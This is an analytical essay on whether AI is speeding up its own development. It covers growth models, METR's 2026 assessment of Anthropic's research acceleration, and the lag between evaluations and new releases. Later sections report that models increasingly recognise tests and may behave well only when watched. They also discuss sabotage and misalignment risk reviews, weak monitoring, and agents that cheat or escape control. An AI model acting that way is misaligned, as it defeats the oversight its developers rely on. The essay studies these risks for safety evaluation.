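The model above ignores AI researchers' need for chips to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. A model produces about 500,000 tokens on tasks that take a person up to a full working day. If AI systems reached expert level and needed no more computing power to run than they do today, OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ.

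Those 20 million would have to share the chips for their experiments. A company that can run 1,000 experiments at a time gains little from a million researchers, each with a new idea to test. A 2025 study by Whitfill and Wu, summarized by Chan and colleagues, examined how far labour can replace computation. The limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not solve this, because they would reduce the computation needed for a given experiment but also raise the scale at which the results have to hold.

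Those who expect acceleration reply that experiments may not have to grow that much. Researchers already predict the performance of large models from very small ones, and millions of automated researchers might find better ways to do this, or choose their experiments more carefully. Eth and Davidson's range of 0.5 to 2 already includes a deduction for scarce computation.

Neither side has the data to settle the matter, so Ho and Whitfill want experiments. A company could, for example, give similar teams different amounts of computation and see how much those with less slow down. Until someone does this, the shortage of chips is a good reason to doubt a forecast of 17 months, but it doesn't justify telling evaluators that they need not prepare for that timeline.

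### Work that cannot go any faster

Some research steps take time no matter how many researchers work on them. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. In the 20-month example, the fourth doubling takes 2.1 months, which is shorter than such a training run.

The standard equation assumes that every improvement immediately helps with the next, but in practice a new system has to exist before it can do research. Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the "generation time". Ord shows that if this time can never fall below some minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential but cannot reach infinity in a finite time, because only a limited number of generations fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Ord considers it plausible that growth would accelerate until generations were as short as possible, continue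 at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

A minimum generation time guarantees evaluators some time between one model and the next, but it does not limit how much better the next model is. The gradualists' plan depends on society learning from systems of intermediate power, and Ord warns that larger gains per release could take away that chance.

Companies might shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by making training more efficient. Eth and Davidson have considered AI that keeps reducing its own training time. But any efficiency gain a company uses to shorten training is not available to increase effective compute. If training becomes ten times as efficient, the company can either finish a three-month run in nine days or use the full three months to train a model with ten times the effective compute.

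Tasks that AI cannot do would also hold research back. A project might have nine weeks of work that AI can do and one week that needs a person. AI that works 100 times as fast as people would cut the total from ten weeks to just over one, and no amount of extra speed could make the project more than ten times as fast. If AI learned more of the work, so that a person had to do only one working day of that last week, the limit would rise to 50 times as fast.

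Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors made growth reach infinity within six years. Whether automation will spread that fast is uncertain, because nobody has good data on which research tasks will resist automation or for how long.

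Some research also has to happen in sequence. A thousand researchers can test a thousand ideas at once, but they can't improve on a result until someone has found it. The conventional model allows for this only through *λ*, and Chan and colleagues point out that economists have checked such models against growth of a few percent a year. Nobody knows whether *λ* would stay the same if the workforce grew a thousandfold. This is perhaps the best reason to distrust estimates based on historical data, since it would apply even if the data were perfect.

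### Ceilings

Every version of the model eventually breaks down. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, call sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption. They note that in nature, frictions usually slow such growth into an S-curve long before it reaches infinity. Ord lists several possible ceilings for AI, including the limits of silicon chips, the limits of neural networks running on those chips, and gaps in the training data that cleverness can't fill.

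A ceiling on software quality would help evaluators only if it were low. In the 20-month example, software quality doubles ten times by month 19.8, reaching 1,024 times its starting level. A hard ceiling at that level would remove only the last three weeks of growth. To keep any three-month cycle from spanning a whole doubling, the ceiling would have to be below eight times the starting level. Growth that slowed gradually would give evaluators more time, but Genewein and colleagues say the point at which frictions would slow AI research is unknown.

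A shortage of data may limit progress more in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. Models can instead learn from their own attempts where a computer can check the answer, as it often can in AI research. In biology, the data may have to come from slow and expensive experiments.

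Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate "narrow" ability at AI research from the "broad" abilities that matter to the economy, and note that one could accelerate without the other. Ord similarly argues that if METR's time horizon went to infinity, that would mean only that a model had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR uses. The model could still lack creativity, for example, or the ability to learn on the job. The distinction matters to evaluators because a narrow explosion might leave a model's skill in the biology laboratory almost unchanged but could improve its hacking, which requires skills close to those used in AI research.

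### A burst without a runaway

AI adds a huge amount of labour when it takes over the research. Arguing about whether *r* is above 1 can distract from this simpler danger, because *r* describes only what happens after the takeover.

Suppose *β* is 1 and *λ* is only 0.5, so *r* is 0.5 and there is no runaway. Software has been doubling every six months, and then AI researchers quickly make the workforce 100 times as large. Since 100^0.5 is 10, progress becomes ten times as fast, and the next doubling takes 0.6 months. Diminishing returns then lengthen the following doublings to 0.8, 1.2, 1.7 and 2.4 months. Software still becomes 32 times as good in less than seven months, while the same gain takes almost 17 months in the 20-month runaway.

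The example assumes that the new workforce arrives almost at once and has enough chips for its experiments. If it arrived over several years, the burst would be much gentler. But the example shows that evaluators should care about how suddenly AI takes over research, as well as *r*. Even if sceptics are right that an intelligence explosion would fizzle out, evaluators could still miss most of it.

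### Slow institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI capability to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they think that people and organizations will have to change before AI has most of its effects, and that this will take longer than improving the technology. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, even runaway progress in software might take years to transform hospitals, courts or factories.

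This argument is strong for the economy but weaker for the dangers that evaluators test for. A hospital has to retrain staff and satisfy regulators before it can use a new model, but a criminal who wants to break into the hospital's computers does not. Chan and colleagues describe the same imbalance in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. A model with harmful aims could also act inside the company that built it, before any outside institution had adopted it.

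Institutions carry out evaluations, so if organizations change more slowly than AI does, evaluators will too, unless they build faster procedures before they need them.

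## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Judging whether AI is speeding up its own development requires facts that only AI companies have, such as how good their unreleased models are and whether people or AI systems are doing the research. Outsiders mostly had to guess at these until Anthropic let METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, study its internal data for 11 weeks in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to and attributes most of the extra speed to AI.

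### What METR found

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for internal models, records of the computation used in training, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and forecasts for a future model, according to the passages quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

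The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's plainer version, that the past year brought as much benchmark progress as the previous two years.

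Three unreleased models are important to this result because a single jump at Mythos Preview could explain the data from the public models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October, so it probably completed two of them while METR was still at work. An earlier estimate, in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

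METR's overall judgment is based on more than the scores. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

They attribute about 80% of today's acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI help alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

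METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more computation every year, but the increase has not sped up in a way that would explain the scores. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode about recursive self-improvement, that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted.

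People still run the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant, though there are signs that it will soon contribute more by itself. One researcher said they had found promising directions because people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". According to Anthropic's own figures, cited by Rodriguez, the share of the company's research that Claude did from start to finish rose from almost none in early 2026 to about a quarter by August, with people supervising.

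METR also looked for anything likely to stop the acceleration in the next 12 months, and found no serious shortage of ideas for better algorithms, of data, or of computation for training and experiments. Anthropic has tried to secure enough computation, and its amended filing for a stock-market listing shows $895.4 billion of computing commitments, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and it is not confident that it has found them all. The theoretical limits on growth may therefore still apply, but later or at a higher speed.

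### What outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers cannot see the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR concedes that the public has to trust its judgment far more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. This is a reasonable worry if the report is right. But the redactions also leave the public evidence weakest on how much of the acceleration AI itself is causing, which is the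 question that matters most for a runaway.

There are still some reasons to trust METR. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they give it free access to their models. Its staff also seem to have changed their minds. They had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and so much progress depends on computation. Team members still disagreed with one another after seeing the internal data.

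Several outside researchers also changed their forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026 and, according to Rodriguez, now admits to having been seriously wrong. These reactions show that the report persuaded well-informed people, but they add little independent evidence because most of those people read the same redacted version. The economist Karthik Tadepalli provided stronger evidence by going through public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result but coming away convinced.

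METR gives reasons why its estimate of the acceleration could be too high or too low. It could be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when measured against other companies' models instead of its own past. METR suggests that the company may have been catching up, or that it had tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals had.

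On the other hand, some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and AECI has sometimes understated what models can do in practice. In mathematics, for example, growth in AI's benchmark scores has not sped up much, but in the same period AI began to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### A step or a steeper slope

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts the scores but attributes part of the rise to the size of Mythos Preview's training run. That run was much larger than those of its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain. If that gain is treated as a single jump, the underlying rate of improvement since October 2025 is only about 1.4 times the old one.

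This is compatible with METR's finding about computation. Computation can grow at its usual average rate but still increase unevenly, because a company trains a very large new model only occasionally. If a large increase falls in the later period, progress will look too slow before it and too fast after it.

A year of scores may not settle this question, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an index used to rise by 16 points a year. In the second row below, the rate doubles at the start. In the third, it rises to 1.4 times its old value, and a large training run also adds nearly 10 points between months 3 and 6.

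| | Start | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rate | 100 | 104 | 108 | 112 | 116 | 132 |
| Rate doubles | 100 | 108 | 116 | 124 | 132 | 164 |
| Step, and 1.4 times the old rate | 100 | 106 | 121 | 126 | 132 | 154 |

The last two rows never differ by more than 5 points during the first year, and they are equal at the end of it. Real scores are not precise enough to tell them apart. For example, Epoch AI scores Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154 on its public index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. A straight line fitted to the first year of the bottom row would give a rate 2.1 times the old one, although the underlying rate is only 1.4 times as high. An interval calculated around such a line mostly reflects how scattered the points are, and much less whether a straight line was the right choice. So although 1.4 lies just outside METR's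 interval of 1.5 to 2.8, that does not refute Ord.

According to Rodriguez, METR repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, with different benchmarks and without certain models, and nearly always got a figure of around two, which makes a fluke less likely. However, leaving out one model would not remove a step if later models start from the same larger base.

The two readings call for different plans. If the rate has doubled, every three-month evaluation cycle now adds 8 points instead of 4. In the bottom row, one cycle adds 15 points and later ones add about 6. A safety buffer of 10 points would be enough for each cycle at the doubled rate, but not for the 15-point cycle.

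Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. They were only the part of the evidence that Anthropic did not redact, and METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. If so, Ord has shown that the public evidence is weaker than it looks, but not that METR is wrong. Outsiders cannot judge how far the redacted evidence resolves Ord's objection, and even people who saw it found several plausible interpretations of some of it. Ord's figure of 1.4 is also within the range that would not surprise METR.

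The blogger nostalgebraist raises a different objection, accepting that the slope has changed but disputing the cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, points out that the industry's best scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI dates this change to April 2024 and estimates the speedup at 90%. According to nostalgebraist, the speedup in 2024 was really OpenAI's, and Anthropic sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Nobody attributed the first change to help from AI agents, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year or so later.

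That benefit can be large. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on an Anthropic article, gives AECI scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 142.5 for the reasoning model o1, two OpenAI models with almost the same pretraining loss. The 15.5-point difference is about what Anthropic's models used to gain in a year. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so the late-arrival explanation holds only if the company took many more months to do reasoning training at scale.

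The timing fits both explanations. Rodriguez notes that the acceleration began around when Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours, as one would expect if AI help were responsible. But Claude probably got much of that ability from reinforcement learning, so nostalgebraist would expect the same timing.

Anthropic's future progress should give better evidence of the cause. If the company has had a delayed, one-off benefit from a new training method, its progress should settle at the new rate. If AI help is the main cause, each better model should speed up work on the next, and the rate should keep rising. METR's remark that some growth rates have recently increased again fits the second explanation slightly better. But early readings look much the same under both explanations, as they did for the slope change and the runaway in the first set of made-up scores.

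Industry-wide figures can mislead for a related reason. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Growth sped up largely because Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year, became a bigger part of the total relative to OpenAI, which had been growing three- to fourfold. METR avoids this problem by comparing one company with its own past.

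### How much faster are the researchers?

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than a doubling. In informal Slack polls, users of its best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure they gave for the earlier Mythos 5 a few months before. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort, and because one person's gain on their own tasks does not speed up the whole company by as much.

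Still, Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a 12-fold gain for researchers conflicts less with a twofold gain in progress than it seems to. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.

AI progress comes from more computation and better algorithms. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while computation still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, which means improving three times as fast.

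Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, the rate at which algorithms improve depends on the square root of labour. Tripling that rate without extra experiments therefore takes nine times the labour. The same steps give these figures for other rates:

| Overall progress | Improvement in algorithms | Research labour needed |
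|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times as fast | 2.6 times as much |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

Allowing for other causes of some of the speed-up, Cotra estimates that doubling the pace takes about four to nine times as much labour. Cotra then raises the estimate to roughly ten times, because a company that works through its ideas faster also runs out of easy ones sooner and needs still more labour to keep up the pace. Ten times the labour here means something like each researcher doing ten days' work in one day, rather than ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way.

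Cotra's estimate is close to the 12-fold figure from Slack, but the agreement proves little. By the same arithmetic, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies anywhere from less than 3 to 25 times the labour. The polls would fit most of that range if respondents exaggerate, and people do seem to misjudge how much AI helps them.

The best-known evidence on this question is a randomized trial that METR ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on software they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown itself is out of date, but programmers may still misjudge how much AI helps them. Those in the trial overrated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. An error of that size would reduce a reported 12-fold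 gain to 8-fold, though larger claims might contain larger errors.

Trials of this kind have become harder to run. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, some programmers declined to take part or held back certain tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The remaining tasks were probably those where AI helped least, so the results would tend to understate its value.

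Counting output avoids relying on people's impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put this figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output.

If coding counts for a third of research output and everything else stays the same, 8 times as much code doubles the total, because the cube root of 8 is 2. If coding counts for half, the total rises by a factor of 2.8. These calculations assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If AI writes long-winded code, or code for projects nobody would have bothered with otherwise, the true gain would be smaller. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

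The combined evidence on productivity makes it likely that AI has made Anthropic's researchers substantially more productive, at least at coding. That evidence is too imprecise to tell whether overall progress is now 1.4 times or twice as fast as before. METR's hidden evidence matters more for that question.

### Anthropic's own line

Anthropic had set itself a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra summarizes the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company reaches the threshold when two conditions hold:

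1. It observes or expects overall progress in capability at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. This is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in computation or other inputs.

The first condition amounts to making two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's description of the policy, by the time this condition is met, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development.

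In May 2026, well before the November assessment, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and METR knew from its own research how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. It noted that much of the evidence, including the company's internal tests of research skill, was not public.

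In the public version of its next risk report, from August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. METR also read a private version, in which the central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator was 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

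The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so a company can truthfully describe the result as below the threshold or about at it. That choice can determine whether strict safeguards apply. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, nevertheless agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, but the two judgments are consistent because the threshold is an early warning. It works like the alarm at the lower end of a safety buffer, but is based on how fast capability is rising instead of how high it is.

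Anthropic changed its position within weeks, in the documents for its stock-market listing. In early November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, after reading METR's assessment, thought that it already had. Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November, two days before its shares began trading. Rodriguez reports that the latest version of the filing at the time of the podcast said that Anthropic had met the threshold, judging both by the current pace and by what it expected from its next models. Anthropic said that it was evaluating the implications, but not what it would do.

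Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is generally scornful of Anthropic's safety announcements, observes that false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. That gives Anthropic a reason not to invent a milestone when writing to investors. Companies also list every danger they can think of in these documents to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so investors could learn little from the phrase "may imminently meet". A statement that the company has crossed its own threshold is more specific, and it commits Anthropic to a policy that is expensive to follow. METR's judgment also supports this, so there is little reason to doubt that the threshold as written has been met. The threshold requires only that AI be a plausible cause, so it can be met even if nostalgebraist turns out to be right about much of the acceleration.

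A threshold based on speed is hard for evaluators to apply quickly because a change in speed takes time to detect. In the made-up series, a doubled rate puts the score only 4 points above the old trend after three months, which is about the size of the error in one score, and 8 points above it after six. At Anthropic the change began around October 2025, and METR published its conclusion 13 months later. The policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress, so the company can act sooner. It can use forecasts for models it has not finished, though outsiders rarely see those forecasts.

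In response to METR's findings, McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, where it stands against its policy, and new safety and security measures. In a related article published on 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argues that the industry must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and considers what companies could measure to agree on limits. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wants them to track how much AI speeds up AI research, how capable finished models are, and how well those models can evade monitoring. Other companies would find the speed-up hard to verify. METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to estimate it, and its estimate still ranges from 1.3 to 3.

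## Is evaluation keeping pace now?

METR needed 11 weeks to estimate how fast one company was improving its models. Evaluators can run short of time even when capability rises smoothly, and they can run out of tests hard enough for the newest models. Both problems appeared in 2026.

### The top of METR's scale

A test can compare models only within a certain range of ability, and it is saturated once the best models get nearly perfect scores. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* points out that models now pass through that range quickly.

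METR has tried to stay ahead of saturation by adding longer tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR's January revision of its tests, raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called for much longer ones. In March, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Just 5 of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so METR could say only that the model's 50% time horizon was "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

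That interval spans 2.7 doublings, or almost ten months of progress at METR's latest rate. Its lower end is below the 12 hours that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, an older and weaker model. The result is therefore compatible with either no progress or a large jump.

Five tasks are too few for a precise estimate. If a model solves 3 out of 5, its true success rate on tasks of that length could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. If it solves 30 out of 50, the range narrows to about 45% to 74%. METR runs each task six times, but this helps less than adding new tasks would, because a model often solves a given task every time or never.

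METR thinks its 228 tasks could still detect a model much more capable than the best ones known at the time. But a developer arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous needs an upper bound on its capability, and a test can't provide one if the model gets a nearly perfect score.

In 2025 several developers responded to this kind of uncertainty by treating their models as dangerous. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that they would help people make biological weapons. Google DeepMind took similar precautions with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. This policy is sensible when safeguards are cheap. It is harder to follow when the only adequate safeguard is to keep the model off the market, because the company then loses revenue over an undemonstrated danger.

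Developers have also relied on opinion when they ran out of tests. *We're actually running out of benchmarks* reports that Anthropic asked its researchers whether Claude could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The researchers said no, but METR has criticized Anthropic's reliance on staff surveys.

### What the November tasks restored

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues raised the upper limit of METR's scale by adding tasks far longer than the old ones, which allowed METR to extend its trend to newer models. The human completion times for these tasks are estimates, according to Newsroom America, so they may be less reliable than times from people who have done the work.

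METR might prefer to estimate because paying people to attempt long tasks is expensive. As a rough example, suppose a task takes a skilled person 160 hours, or four working weeks. Four people would need 640 hours to attempt it, which would cost $96,000 at $150 an hour, a rate METR has used in other research. Fifty such tasks would cost almost $5 million. The best time horizon has been growing about tenfold a year, so raising the top of the scale from 16 hours to 160 would keep it useful for roughly one more year.

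Other test makers face the same economics. In 2024, many academics were shocked that GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, had cost about $100,000 to create. METR and Epoch AI built a set of long programming tasks called MirrorCode, but models seem to have partly saturated it before they finished building it.

METR has also tried a task with no top score. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a language model fastest, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR compared how much people and AI agents have to spend to achieve the same further improvement. It defined an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and people do equally well. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the same money.

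The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run and estimated their horizons at between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 improved speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise.

Better models can keep scoring higher on such a task, at least until the training program nears its physical limits. But this is only one project, and METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. The project also provides little evidence about work that a computer cannot score.

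The November update includes some work of that kind, such as designing an evaluation or judging philosophical arguments. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, because people have to decide how good each answer is and may disagree. METR can now measure longer programming tasks than it could in March, but these tasks are still tidier than real work, so METR cannot infer much from them about how well a model would run a research project.

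### Weeks of testing, weeks between models

A time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks. In theory the thousand or so runs need only a day, but the software breaks, some tasks need fixing, and people have to check suspicious runs.

That is close to what the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2024 for its automated tests, the quickest of its three tiers.

Reviewing a developer's own safety case takes more time. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), posted on 12 March, examined an 11 February document about Claude Opus 4.6. On 20 October, METR published a review of a later risk report, which covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. The table compares these with other cases from 2026, and its last column shows how much the best time horizon would grow over each period if it doubled every 3.6 months.

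| Evaluation | Begins with | Ends with | Time | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on Astra's hacking ability | First serious suspicion, 7 August | Published conclusion, 1 September | 25 days | 1.2 times |
| METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report | Date of the report, 11 February | Review, 12 March | 29 days | 1.2 times |
| METR on Mythos Preview's time horizon | Tests in March | Published estimate, 8 May | 5 to 10 weeks | 1.3 to 1.5 times |
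| METR on faster progress at Anthropic | Start of work, 12 August | Published report, 5 November | 12 weeks | 1.7 times |
| METR's review of the August risk report | Models as of 15 July | Review, 20 October | 14 weeks | 1.8 times |

These periods include time spent writing and, in some cases, deciding what to keep secret, so the testing itself took less time. METR also publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public. Still, people outside can't use a warning until evaluators share it.

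New models arrive on a similar timescale. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. The two longest evaluations in the table would not have fitted into the 48 days between those releases.

Evaluators can also choose not to test every model. By the summer of 2026, METR's list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. METR says it has limited capacity and may skip some releases. A few gaps have little effect on a chart of the long-run trend, but they matter more if one of the missing models has a dangerous ability that the others lack.

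At the current rate of growth, outside evaluators are often about one model behind. This lag is serious but perhaps manageable, since capability did not quite double even during the slowest review, which took 14 weeks. If growth became three times as fast, capability would rise more than sixfold in that time.

### Models in use before release

Counting from a model's release date makes evaluators look faster than they are, because a company's staff can use a model long before customers do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the company held Mythos back from February to June. METR tested an early version in March and published its estimate in May, so the public got the estimate two to three months after Anthropic had the model.

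Delaying a model's release gives evaluators more time to test for skills that would help criminals. But if the model might have harmful aims of its own, they need to finish testing before the developer's staff let it write code and run experiments, which could happen the day its training ends.

If internal use speeds up research, it also leaves less time to check each new model before that model helps build the next one, as Rodriguez warns.

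On 15 July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was one it used only internally. The company judged it slightly better overall than Mythos 5, then its strongest released model. METR's public chart leaves out internal-only models, and METR tells readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

METR has begun to assess models inside companies instead of waiting for their release. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would escape human control. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. Before release is the right time to assess a model, but companies would have to allow such work every time they began to use a much stronger one.

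### Abilities and intentions

Evaluators also want to know how a model tends to behave. A smooth capability curve is much less helpful for this, because a model may behave well only when it detects that it is being tested.

AI models appear to be recognizing evaluations more often. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, according to system card passages quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

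In a made-up example, three successive models misbehave in 10% of the situations they take to be real, and never when they recognize a test.

| Share of tests the model recognizes | Misbehaviour in tests | Misbehaviour in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 90% | 1% | 10% |

A plot of the test results would show behaviour improving steadily even though it had not improved. This can happen without a sudden gain in ability in any of the models. More frequent testing would not help, because it would only add points to a misleading line.

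METR's October review covers the section on misalignment in Anthropic's 186-page risk report from August 2026. A misaligned model has aims that differ from those its developers intended. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic treats misalignment more formally than the dangers from automated research or from chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low.

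METR's best guess was that this conclusion was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that the methods used would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

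An argument that rests on limited capability weakens with every better model, even if progress is smooth. It also requires evaluators to show that a model still lacks certain abilities, which is difficult when the model scores near the maximum on their tests. METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic could therefore stop holding before anyone has a better way to measure intentions.

METR had raised related doubts in its March review of the report on Opus 4.6. It considered the risk of sabotage low then too. According to PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*, a machine-written summary, METR worried that the model's awareness of tests might weaken the assessment and that some harmful behaviour might have gone undetected.

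### Can AI speed up evaluation?

If AI can speed up the development of models, it might also speed up their testing, and it already does some of that work. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs in which an agent may have cheated, and people then check those runs. ErnestScribbler had AI write nearly all the code for a reanalysis of METR's time horizons.

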